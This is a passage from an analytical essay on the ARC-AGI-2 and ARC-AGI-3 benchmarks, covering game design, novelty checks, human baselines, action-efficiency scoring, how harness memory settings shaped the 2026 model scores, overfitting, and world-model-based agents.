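The conditions were too different to draw that conclusion. Beger and colleagues ran Gemini at low reasoning effort and gave it one attempt per test input, whereas ARC Prize allows two. Claude Opus 4.6, with a thinking budget of 120,000 tokens, scored almost as well on P-ARC (64%) as on ARC-AGI-2 (mid-60s), so lower effort could explain much of Gemini's result. The difficulty estimate is also only the team's impression, since two or three colleagues tried each task and nobody recorded their times. A rerun at full effort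 with a proper human baseline would be far more informative, but the team has since published the tasks, so they are a fresh test only for models trained before then.

Changing the notation, as in the experiment that gave GPT-5.2 symbols instead of digits, is easier but tests less, because a model that had practised on the ideas behind the tasks would still recognise many of them in the new notation.

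The companies could settle the matter more directly by training a model twice, once with ARC-like tasks and once without, as critics had proposed for o3. They could also disclose how many such tasks they trained their models on and where the tasks came from. ARC Prize can't inspect the training data.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a different kind of test, don't clearly separate the explanations. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The gap could come from narrow practice on grid puzzles, but ARC-AGI-3 also requires exploration and planning, which a good puzzle solver might lack. In September, GPT-6 scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 and 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3. Either a broad improvement in reasoning or practice on games would explain the ARC-AGI-3 score.

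### Why matched sets made practice easier

The Foundation concluded from ARC-AGI-2 that testing true generalization requires hidden tasks that are *out-of-distribution*, meaning drawn from a different range of problems than the published ones. But it had deliberately drawn ARC-AGI-2's hidden tasks from the same range. It describes the three evaluation sets online as statistically similar and expects the scores of a solver that hasn't overfitted to differ by less than one percentage point across them.

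Matching the difficulty of the sets removes most of the ambiguity that surrounded score gaps such as icecuber's on ARC-AGI-1. It also lets researchers estimate their score on the hidden tasks without using those tasks up.

But the same property helps a developer who wants to practise for the test. The 120 public evaluation tasks serve as a realistic mock exam with answers. The developer can write a generator, train a model on its output and test the model on the public tasks. If the score goes up, the developer can generate more tasks of that kind. If it doesn't, they can change the generator. As long as the improvement isn't limited to those 120 tasks, the score on the hidden tasks should rise by about as much.

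According to ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, the Foundation monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of overfitting. A model that has memorized the public answers will show such a gap, but the comparison won't detect a model that has practised on the whole range of ARC-like tasks. That model will do well on both sets, and its scores will be as consistent as those of a model that had never practised.

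The Foundation could have matched the sets on human difficulty without matching them on the kinds of task. For example, it could have put all the tasks with legends in the hidden sets and filled the public set with other tasks that people find equally hard. The comparison between people and models would still be fair. But if a model then scored 80% on the public set and 50% on the hidden one, researchers couldn't tell from the scores alone whether it had memorized public answers or was bad at legends. They also couldn't estimate their hidden score from the public one.

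The hidden tasks can also differ only so much from the public ones, because they must rely on Core Knowledge and be solvable by ordinary people. A developer who knows this can generate practice tasks far beyond the published examples. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation accepted less comparable scores in exchange for more novelty, and designed the hidden games to share few mechanics with the public ones.

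## How ARC-AGI-3 tries to guarantee new games

An ARC-AGI-3 game opens on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or click on the grid, but nothing explains what the controls do, what the coloured shapes are or how to win. In its prompt, ARC Prize tells AI models only that they are playing a game, that their goal is to win, and how to submit an action.

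The game does nothing until the player acts. It then shows a new picture, sometimes after a short animation, and waits again, so fast reactions don't help. Each game takes its controls from the same set: five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) studies six games from a preview that ARC Prize ran in 2025. In one, ls20, the player has only four arrow keys, while in another, ft09, the player can click on any of the 4,096 cells.

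The only feedback the player gets is finishing a level and moving on to the next, or running out of steps and restarting the level. In the first level of ls20, the player has to move around and use an object that changes the shape of a key until the key opens the exit. The second level adds items that refill the player's steps, and in the third, the key's colour matters as well as its shape. By the last level, the player can see only part of the grid.

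Every game has at least six levels. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper about a game-playing agent, the 25 public games have 183 levels. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), Liu, Warrier and colleagues went through the source code of these games and counted 320 rules that a player needs in order to finish them. That is about 13 rules per game, or slightly fewer than two per level.

### From half a page to a finished game

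The Foundation set up its own game studio to make the benchmark. Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that it hired eleven game developers. A developer started with a half-page specification, which the rest of the team criticised before anyone wrote code. The developer then built a prototype for colleagues to play. Next, outsiders who had never seen the game tried it. If they couldn't finish it, the developer reworked it. Otherwise the game was done, and the Foundation assigned it to the public set or one of the hidden sets.

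The team began with Unity, a standard commercial game engine, but found it too slow to work with and wrote a simpler one in Python. The new engine runs at 1,000 frames per second or more, so a program can play a million moves in about 17 minutes.

Thinking of new games was often harder than programming them. ARC Prize asked the public for game ideas on its *ARC-AGI-3* preview page and told donors that $5,000 would pay for one new game. It eventually tested 414 candidate games on people and kept 135, though some of the 414 may have been reworked versions of others.

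Developers had to follow design rules intended to keep outside knowledge from helping. Like the grid puzzles, games may rely only on Core Knowledge, which here includes gravity and bouncing. They may not contain letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as flowers or keys, or conventions such as green for "go". The Foundation keeps the games' names private and publishes only four-character codes, because a name could give away the goal.

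A game can remind players of familiar things without depicting them. ARC Prize describes ls20 neutrally, as a game in which a symbol has to go through transformations before it can reach the goal, while Rudakov and colleagues call the symbol a key and the goal a door. Even if a developer avoids drawing a key, many players will think of locks when one thing has to match another before the way opens.

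Other rules concern difficulty. The first level has to be easy, because it takes the place of instructions. Later levels should get harder by combining what the player has already learned. The Foundation discourages games that have a single rule and just grow bigger.

### Checks against winning by accident

A level that a player can win by pressing keys at random doesn't test anything. The Foundation therefore runs programs that play each game randomly for up to a million moves, and these programs must not win any level after the first. The runs also expose crashes and other bugs.

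Another program maps the level by trying every available action from the opening position, recording the position each one leads to, and repeating the process from each new position. If two routes lead to the same position, the program merges them. From this map, it can calculate how likely a random player is to win. If a position offers four actions, the chance of winning from it is the average of the chances from the four positions that follow, so the program can work backwards from the winning positions. On large levels, where the map is incomplete, it can still put limits on the probability.

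The Foundation accepts a level only if random play wins it no more than once in 10,000 tries. If a level has four keys and only one winning sequence of presses, that sequence must be at least seven presses long, because random play would find a six-press sequence once in 4,096 tries and a seven-press sequence once in 16,384. The first level of ls20 is far over the limit, at one win in 355 tries, but the Foundation tolerates this in opening levels, which also count least towards the score.

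Random play is a weak test, however. Rudakov and colleagues wrote a program that isn't trained and isn't designed to understand a game. It maps the positions it has visited and always goes to the nearest untried action, starting with clicks on the most prominent objects. With up to 96,000 moves per game, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the preview games. The method works because the games are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same position always has the same result.

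Some of those preview levels were also easy to win by chance. A random player with only 4,000 moves per game finished six levels across three of the games, so at least three of the six weren't opening levels. The limit of 1 in 10,000 addresses that problem but doesn't stop a systematic search, so the Foundation also relies on a score that penalises extra moves.

### The novelty test

The Foundation requires each game to be new compared with existing video games and with the other games in the benchmark. As a practical test, it considers two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

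Suppose one game takes 400 lines of code to solve and another takes 600, for a total of 1,000. If a joint program of 500 lines or fewer can solve both, the pair fails. If the joint program needs 700 lines, the pair passes, even though the games share about 300 lines of logic. The test uses code length as a proxy for ideas. If both games involve pushing blocks into holes, the joint program needs the code for pushing only once.

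The 50% threshold is more lenient than it looks. A 500-line program that solves both games also solves the longer game by itself, so the 600-line solution can't have been the shortest one. If the separate solutions are as short as possible, the joint program needs at least 600 lines, and this pair can't fail. Two games could then fail only if their solutions were equally long and a single program of that length solved both. For example, two games whose 500-line solutions have 450 lines in common would count as distinct, because the joint program would have 550 lines, only 45% shorter than the total of 1,000.

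People rarely write the shortest possible program, so in practice the test can catch more than near-copies. A developer might write two long solutions and then notice a general method that handles both games in far fewer lines. But the result depends on who writes the programs and which ready-made functions they can use. The Foundation doesn't report how many pairs it checked or rejected. The 135 games form 9,045 pairs, so it seems unlikely that anyone wrote a joint program for every pair.

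Comparing games in pairs also misses a game that borrows from several others. Suppose games A and B each take 400 lines to solve, and game C takes 400 lines, half from A and half from B. A program that solves both A and C would have 600 lines, 25% fewer than the two separate solutions, and so would a program for B and C. Game C passes both comparisons, but someone who can solve A and B only has to combine their existing code to solve it.

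### Likeness to games outside the benchmark

For a language model, the most important comparison is between a new game and the model's training data, which includes descriptions and source code for a huge number of puzzles and video games. Developers can avoid obvious copies, but nobody can check a new game against all of that data.

Liu and colleagues found that players sometimes compare the games to things outside them. They recorded people thinking aloud as they played the public games and collected the published reasoning of AI agents. Players drew such analogies in 37 of 144 completed human runs (26%) and 26 of 119 successful AI runs (22%). One agent related lf52 to peg solitaire, where a piece jumps over its neighbour into an empty hole. Another interpreted ft09 as Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a lamp also switches the lamps next to it.

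In the human runs, players worked out 4% of the rules before seeing them in action. In the runs of five AI agents, the figure was between 7% and 11%. The AI figures may partly reflect earlier exposure to these games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out that some recent models came out after the public games, and that a model might recognise a game from its pictures even if researchers hide its name.

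Resemblance to a familiar game can also mislead players. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records from two models that scored below 1%. The models repeatedly mistook the games for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and other classics, then wasted actions on moves that would have made sense in those games. One of them took ls20 for Breakout. People make such mistakes too. One of Liu and colleagues' participants took an object in bp35 for a teleport pipe from the Mario games but dropped the idea when it didn't work.

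An agent that sees a useful resemblance has less to discover for itself, but one that follows a misleading resemblance has to notice its mistake and recover. The novelty test detects neither kind because it compares only the solutions of games within the benchmark, not their appearance.

### Why the hidden games differ on purpose

Most ARC-AGI-2 tasks are public, whereas 110 of the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 are hidden, half of them semi-private and half private. The 25 public games are demonstrations rather than training material. The Foundation chose them to be clear and fun, and left out many kinds of rule so that dense practice would help less than it believes it did on ARC-AGI-2. It describes the hidden games as more varied, with deeper combinations of rules.

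Lukas Donkers, the first game developer the Foundation hired, told Push to Talk that training on the public games probably wouldn't help much with the hidden ones because the games are so different.

Because the hidden games are meant to differ from the public ones, public scores are a poor guide to hidden scores. ARC-AGI-2 avoided this problem by matching its sets. Outsiders also have to trust the Foundation's claim that the hidden games are different, because it has released human replays only for the public ones.

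### How people did

The Foundation tested people three days a week at a centre in San Francisco. Participants tried about nine games each in 90-minute sessions. They had one attempt per game, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes and a cutoff at 30. They received $115 to $140 plus $5 for every game they finished, and nobody told them the games were part of an AI test. The Foundation's paper counts 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458.

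About ten people tried each game, and the Foundation included it only if at least two of them finished every level. As with ARC-AGI-2, this rule guarantees that each game is solvable by people, but not that a typical person can solve it. In ARC Prize's results for the public games, 145 of 342 plays (42%) were complete solutions. All ten players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

Two successes out of ten is weak evidence that ordinary people find a game easy. A game that only one person in twenty can finish would still have a 9% chance of being finished by at least two of ten players, and the Foundation tested hundreds of candidate games.

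The 100% for humans and the under 1% for AI measure different things, as a critic who posts as momom2 points out. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished. The AI figure is the average score of a single player, and the typical participant would also fall well short of 100% on that measure. The critic calls the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that the Foundation chose its measures to produce the result it wanted. That is too harsh, because the Foundation openly states its rule for including games and publishes the success rates for the public ones.

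### Scoring by number of actions

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), depends on which levels an agent finishes and how many actions it takes. Only actions in the game count, not reasoning, taking notes or running code outside the game.

Each level has a human baseline. ARC Prize ranks the people who finished the level by how many actions they used and takes the one in the middle. With an even number of people, it takes the slower of the two in the middle. For each level the agent finishes, the score is

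level score = (human baseline / agent's actions)²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero. The score for each game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. The final RHAE is the average over all games.

Here is an example with five levels, the number the Foundation also uses to explain its formula, though real games have at least six:

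| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | not finished | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 5.5 and the weights to 15, so the agent gets 5.5/15, or about 37%. It finished four of the five levels and needed 90 actions where the human baseline was 60. If it had matched the baseline on all four, it would have scored 10/15, or 67%. ARC Prize also caps the score at 67% for an agent that fails the last of five levels, however fast it is on the earlier ones.

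To save money, the Foundation stops an agent that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. In the example, the agent would have had 200 actions for the last level. Finishing at that limit would have earned only 4% of the level's score, so the rule hardly affects scores. But it does end slow searches, such as a program that has to try 1,000 actions on a level with a baseline of 20. The Foundation stops that program after 100 actions, though it would have scored only 0.04% for the level if it had continued.

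An agent that beats the baseline can earn more than full marks for a level, which helps make up for a slow level elsewhere. The Foundation's explanations put the maximum score for a level at 115%, but the formula in its paper squares a ratio of up to 1.15, which gives 132%.

This bonus dates from 14 April 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). Until then, the baseline was the second-best player's performance on each level, and no level could count for more than 100%. ARC Prize had noticed that on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution, so scoring against one of the best players partly rewarded luck. It reports that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point. On the same day, it released new versions of 15 of the 25 public games.

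The new baseline still doesn't represent an average person, because it includes only people who finished the level, and only those who finished the earlier levels reach the later ones. In bp35, the baseline for the last level comes from the slower of just two players.

### What interaction adds

A grid puzzle's author chooses the demonstration pairs, and the solver sees them all at once and can assume they are enough to find the rule. In a game, players have to produce the evidence by acting, without knowing in advance which actions will be informative. Liu and colleagues estimate that 9% of people's actions served only to gather information, while another 28% both gathered information and pursued a goal. Players also have to work out what the goal is, and the researchers recorded 57 occasions on which a person didn't know the goal of the level.

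This is an obstacle for a prepared solver. An agent that has practised with a hundred kinds of door may still have to use some actions to find out which kind it is facing. But interaction doesn't make a game harder to memorize. Because the games are deterministic, a list of winning moves works every time, and the Foundation has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Secrecy protects the hidden games from this, just as it protected the grid puzzles.

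Interaction doesn't rule out practice either. The Foundation published its game engine in January 2026, so anyone can write more games in the same format, or have a language model write them. Checking whether an agent has finished a level is as easy as checking whether a grid is correct, so the training loop that the Foundation suspects is behind the ARC-AGI-2 scores could work here too. It took eleven developers to make games that are fair, varied and enjoyable, but practice games don't have to be. The Foundation relies partly on what companies disclose to keep specially prepared systems off the official leaderboard. Kamradt says that ARC Prize asks every company whether it has trained on ARC and, if so, how.

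A developer also knows a lot about the hidden games in advance. They come from the same studio and follow the same published design rules, so the first level will be easy and later levels will build on earlier ones. An agent can plan its exploration around these conventions even if every mechanic is new to it. Each game is also fixed, because someone finished making it before the agent plays it. After GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum on the benchmark, ARC Prize acknowledged in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

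Liu and colleagues suggest that future games should contradict what players expect, for example by changing how terrain or characters normally behave. They also suggest programming only simple local rules and letting the parts interact to produce larger effects that even the developer hasn't written down. Both changes would make analogies to familiar games less useful. They would probably also make the games harder for people, who rely on the same expectations, and the Foundation keeps a game only if at least two of about ten people can finish it.

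## What the ARC-AGI-3 scores of 2026 show

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5% on the hidden games. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. Models improved a great deal in between, but part of the rise came from a change in the harness. The harness is the software around the model, and it determines how much the model can remember. ARC Prize now reports scores for two harnesses.

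| Tested in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

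All of these scores are for the 55 semi-private games. The March score comes from *ARC-AGI-3*, the Opus 5 score from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and both GPT-6 Astra scores from ARC Prize. For the last three models, Faisal gives the Standard scores and ARC Prize gives the higher ones. Fable's 97.7% is presumably a Provider Adapter score, since it is so far above the model's Standard score.

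A model with a score of 0.5% has made very little progress. In a six-level game, the first level carries 1/21 of the weight, so a model that matches the human baseline on that level and completes no others scores 4.8% for the game. If it did this in one game out of ten and failed the first level of all the others, its overall score would be about 0.5%. A score of 100% means full marks in every game, so the benchmark can't measure any further improvement.

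Many models still score very low on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% in November, compared with 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. A few weeks earlier, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scored 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2.

In the 2026 competition, programs had to play the private games offline. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. Because the programs ran offline, this result can't come from a leak through a company's servers. It is also impressive in a different way from the commercial results, since each program had only nine hours on a single graphics card.

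### What each harness lets a model remember

Under the Standard harness, ARC Prize discards a model's private reasoning after every action and carries forward only its reply, including any notes in it. For example, a model playing ls20 might infer at its twelfth action that touching a certain object changes the shape of the key. If it replies only with "up", it no longer has that inference at the thirteenth action. It can still see that the key changed, but it has to work out why again.

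The early harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A picture has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold about 42 pictures. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of vc33, so a model that played equally well would no longer be able to see the start of the level when it reached the end.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines a Provider Adapter harness alongside the Standard one. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses *compaction*, in which the system replaces a long conversation with a summary and continues from there.

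In July, OpenAI drew attention to the problem in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that turning on both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth. They explain that OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and deploys them that way in its own products. With its reasoning retained, the model thought for less time before each action and stuck to more coherent plans.

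OpenAI stood to gain from this result because Claude Opus 5 had taken first place five days earlier with 30.2%. The Decoder reported that Sol's 38.3% beat that score, but Sol was scored on the public games and Opus 5 on the hidden ones. The comparison within OpenAI's experiment is sounder because it used the same model and games throughout.

François Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. The Decoder quotes him as saying that settings are fair if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and every customer can use them. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he considers this acceptable as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported.

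ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra under both harnesses in September, at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard, score | Provider Adapter, score | Standard, cost | Provider Adapter, cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

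More reasoning lowered the cost, because Astra needed fewer actions and ARC Prize made fewer requests. Under the Standard harness, raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum also raised the score by 24 points. Under the Provider Adapter, it made almost no difference to the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. At that setting there is presumably little private reasoning to keep, so much of the gain may come from compaction or from working that the model wrote out in its replies.

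TNW also warns against the most widely shared comparison, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. Under the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

Which harness is fairer depends on the comparison. For comparing models with people, the Provider Adapter seems closer to how people played, because they could remember what they had thought a minute earlier. For comparing companies, the Standard harness gives every model the same memory, but it partly tests how well a model takes notes. The harness also affects the ranking, since Fable 5.2 leads under the Standard harness but GPT-6.2 Astra leads overall.

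Neither score shows how a model compares with a typical person. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

### What the low scores had to do with novelty

ARC Prize had presented the scores below 1% as evidence that models couldn't cope with unfamiliar situations. But on the same 55 games, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort scored 62.7% or 98.6%, depending on the harness, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% or 97.5%. The games were equally new to each model in both runs, so the gaps of 36 and 48 points must come mainly from how the harness handled memory.

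A low score under the Standard harness is therefore weak evidence that a game is fundamentally new, because a model might fail a conventional game if it did not retain what it had learned about the controls.

This also complicates ARC Prize's account of why the early models failed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the hidden games. ARC Prize found two common patterns in their failures besides false analogies with classic games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes both in detail.

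In one pattern, a model identified what individual actions did but never combined the observations. In the game cd82, Opus had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never concluded that it had to turn the container the right way before pouring. ARC Prize interpreted this as a failure to build a model of the game. But a model that loses its reasoning after each action could easily fail in this way, even if it would have connected the two facts had both been available at once.

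In the other pattern, a model won a level with a wrong theory and then kept using it. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleported its character, but the game is about pushing objects and matching shapes. On the second level, Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered. Forgetting is a less convincing explanation here, because Opus carried a wrong theory forward without testing it.

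Memory explains only part of the early failures. GPT-5.6 Sol remained below the average human tester on the public games even with both settings on. Later models also did far better under the Standard harness, which suggests they had become better at exploring, taking notes or forming theories.

### Two kinds of overfitting

The Foundation distinguishes two ways a good score on the games could mislead the public. One is *task-specific overfitting*, where a developer builds an agent with knowledge of the public games and then tests it on those same games. That knowledge can be in the model's training data or in the harness. The extreme case is a list of recorded winning moves. Because outsiders can't check what a developer knew, *ARC-AGI-3* permanently bars public-set scores from the official leaderboard. Developers report them instead on ARC Prize's separate *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*,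 and ARC Prize normally doesn't verify them.

The public games can mislead honest developers too. ARC Prize reports that Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, who took third place in the competition's midyear prize round, found that tests on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores.

*Domain-specific overfitting* occurs when someone prepares an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. The Foundation's two examples are a model trained on large numbers of generated lookalike games and a harness containing strategies for this kind of game. Hidden games prevent task-specific overfitting but not domain-specific overfitting.

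The Foundation's main experiment on this tested a harness by Alexis Fox, Junlin Wang, Paul Rosu and Bhuwan Dhingra of Duke University. The harness lets a model write Python code to look up and process its past observations, so it doesn't have to keep them all in its context. The researchers developed it on three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and it solved all three with about as many actions as people needed. The Foundation then tried it on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen.

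On a variant of tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored 0% either way. One of the Foundation's two conclusions, which seems right, is that the format of the games wasn't what held models back, since the same model could play the tr87 variant almost perfectly through the same interface.

It also concludes that the performance of such harnesses on games their designers have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones, but this evidence doesn't support a claim that general. The designers hadn't seen tr87 either, so the 97.1% shows that performance did carry over to that game. And bp35 is one of the hardest public games for people, so the harness may have failed there because the game was too difficult for Opus 4.6.

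The contrast shows that one harness can help a lot on some games and not at all on others. It doesn't show how much of the help came from game-specific advice, because the harness also gave the model a searchable memory, which we now know makes a large difference by itself. Faisal reports that Fox and colleagues later won the competition's paper prize with a similar idea, a complete record of what the model saw and did, which the model can search with code.

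The Foundation had expected something like this. It wrote in April that the most general ideas from outside harnesses would probably end up inside the companies' own systems, as written-out reasoning had. Retained reasoning and compaction are both general, since OpenAI also uses them for ordinary chat and programming work.

### Whether the models practised on similar games

Researchers published their generators for the grid puzzles and the solvers they trained on the generated puzzles, so others could measure how much that training helped. No public collection of generated games seems to have played a comparable role in ARC-AGI-3.

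Anyone could build a level generator with the Foundation's open engine. A search program could check that each generated level can be won and discard levels that random play wins too often.

In one documented case from the competition, Frieder used reinforcement learning to train a version of a model on recordings of the system's own attempts, and switched to that version after six of the nine hours. The competition allows such preparation, but the official leaderboard is supposed to discount it.

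Much less is public about the commercial models. After Claude Opus 5's score jumped to 30.2%, The Decoder wrote that Anthropic hadn't explained the gain and that targeted data and reinforcement learning were plausible causes. That is a guess, but nobody outside the companies can rule it out, for Opus 5 or for the models that followed.

The scores are indirect evidence, but they make it unlikely that GPT-6 Astra had memorized solutions to the hidden games, for instance from earlier tests on OpenAI's servers. A memorized list of moves would work under any harness, but Astra's score fell from 98.6% to 62.7% when it lost its private reasoning, and fell further when it had less time to think. We would expect this from a model that had to work out the games as it played.

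The same argument doesn't rule out that models practised on lookalike games. Such practice would teach a model what kinds of rules to look for, but the model would still have to find out which ones applied and keep track of them.

Models with training data from after the games came out may also have been trained on the public games' source code, discussions of them and other people's solutions. The hidden games differ from the public ones, but a model could still learn the format, the controls and the studio's habits from this material. In September, *Schema* put the best score under the official basic harness at 30% among models whose training data ended before the games came out.

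Results for small models are weak evidence that companies did not have a large stock of practice games. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, a month before Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%. A company with such a stock would have had little reason to keep it from its smaller models. But a small model may benefit less from practice games, and the two scores may come from different harnesses.

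The best evidence for a general skill comes from games made independently of ARC Prize. In DiG-bench, released in August 2026, the player sees only short strings of letters, digits and symbols and must work out both the rules and how to win. In one game, the player tests strings against a hidden rule and then classifies new ones, losing a life for each mistake. *Schema* reports that GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games at maximum effort under a basic harness, and 11 at medium effort.

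These games look nothing like coloured grids, so practice on ARC-AGI-3 lookalikes would probably help only if it had taught Astra something broader about investigating unknown rules. OpenAI may also have trained it on many other kinds of puzzle game. The result is therefore evidence against narrow preparation for ARC-AGI-3 as the explanation, but not against preparation for interactive puzzles in general.

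### How successful agents play

Many of the best agents write down a theory of the game and test it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, compare this to how a physicist works. Their harness, called Schema, has the model express the rules of a game as a program that predicts the next picture from the current one and an action. It then goes through four steps:

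1. The model writes or revises the program.
2. The harness replays every past action in the program and reports each wrong prediction.
3. A search looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a chosen goal inside the program. This uses no actions in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the game does something the program didn't predict.

On the third level of ls20, for example, the program might predict that an orange key will stay orange when the player crosses a certain object. In the real game, the key turns blue. The harness cancels the rest of the plan, and the model adds a rule about colours.

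With Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2% on the public games. Anthropic's general coding software, which also lets the model keep notes and run code, scored 58.7% with the same model. Schema finished all 183 levels with 57% as many actions as the human baseline. These scores are self-reported and come from public games, so they are weak evidence of performance on the hidden ones. The project's earlier result of about 99% was somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model to rerun any game with a score below 80% and kept the better score.

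Their comparisons between versions of the harness are more informative. They used Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the longest human baselines:

| Version of the harness | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without checks against past actions | 62.3% |
| Without search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Rules in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without stopping at wrong predictions | 52.4% |

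Ignoring wrong predictions was the most harmful change. On the second level of ls20, a version without the stopping rule planned to refuel at the same station twice. It continued its plan for 42 actions after the first sign of an error, returned to the empty station and ran out of energy.

Checking the program against past observations prevented a subtler mistake. In ar25, the player moves pieces and mirrors until the reflections match a target. Without this replay check, Opus made a change to its program that fitted the current level better, but the share of past observations the program reproduced dropped from 97.7% to 65.2%. A similar mistake occurred in ka59, where the model kept a theory after winning one level with it by chance.

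Sergey Rodionov's study *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* suggests that stronger models depend less on such support. Rodionov compared four agents on the 25 public games. All could write and run code, but the first only had to describe the game in text. The second had to maintain a program that modelled the game, the third also had to simplify its program regularly, and the fourth had to do both and check its program against everything it had observed.

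With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the agent with the checks always scored highest, sometimes narrowly and at considerably greater expense. But using a better model or giving it more time to reason often made more difference than changing the agent. With GPT-5.5, the text-only agent beat the one that had to maintain a program without checks. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text-only agent finished every level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Sol came out after the games, so earlier exposure to them could partly explain the result.

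GPT-6 Astra seems to do much of this without being told to. ARC Prize found that it wrote the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the situation and plan moves. Similarly, ARC Prize reports that hand-made tools made The Duck, the small Tufa Labs coding agent that won the midyear round, perform worse, and that the team credited its gains to better models and the ability to see the board as an image.

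This looks like real adaptation within a game. The agent starts without the rules, gathers evidence by acting, and ends with a theory that correctly predicts what happens next. A solver that only recognised familiar games would not need to correct its theory along the way, but in Schema's tests those corrections added 10 to 20 points.

However, this adaptation happens under favourable conditions. The games follow exact rules, so one wrong prediction proves that the theory is wrong or incomplete. In a noisier setting, an agent would first have to decide whether a wrong prediction came from a mistake in its theory or from chance. The model also builds its theory from ideas it already has, such as keys, mirrors and refuelling, and nobody knows how many of these it learned from similar games in training.

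### ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to release it in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation.

The organisers will need a different way to score inventions. In all three versions so far, a program can check success exactly, but an invention has no single correct answer to check against. If people judge the results, testing will be slow and judges may disagree. If a program judges them, developers may be able to build a similar one and train their models against it.
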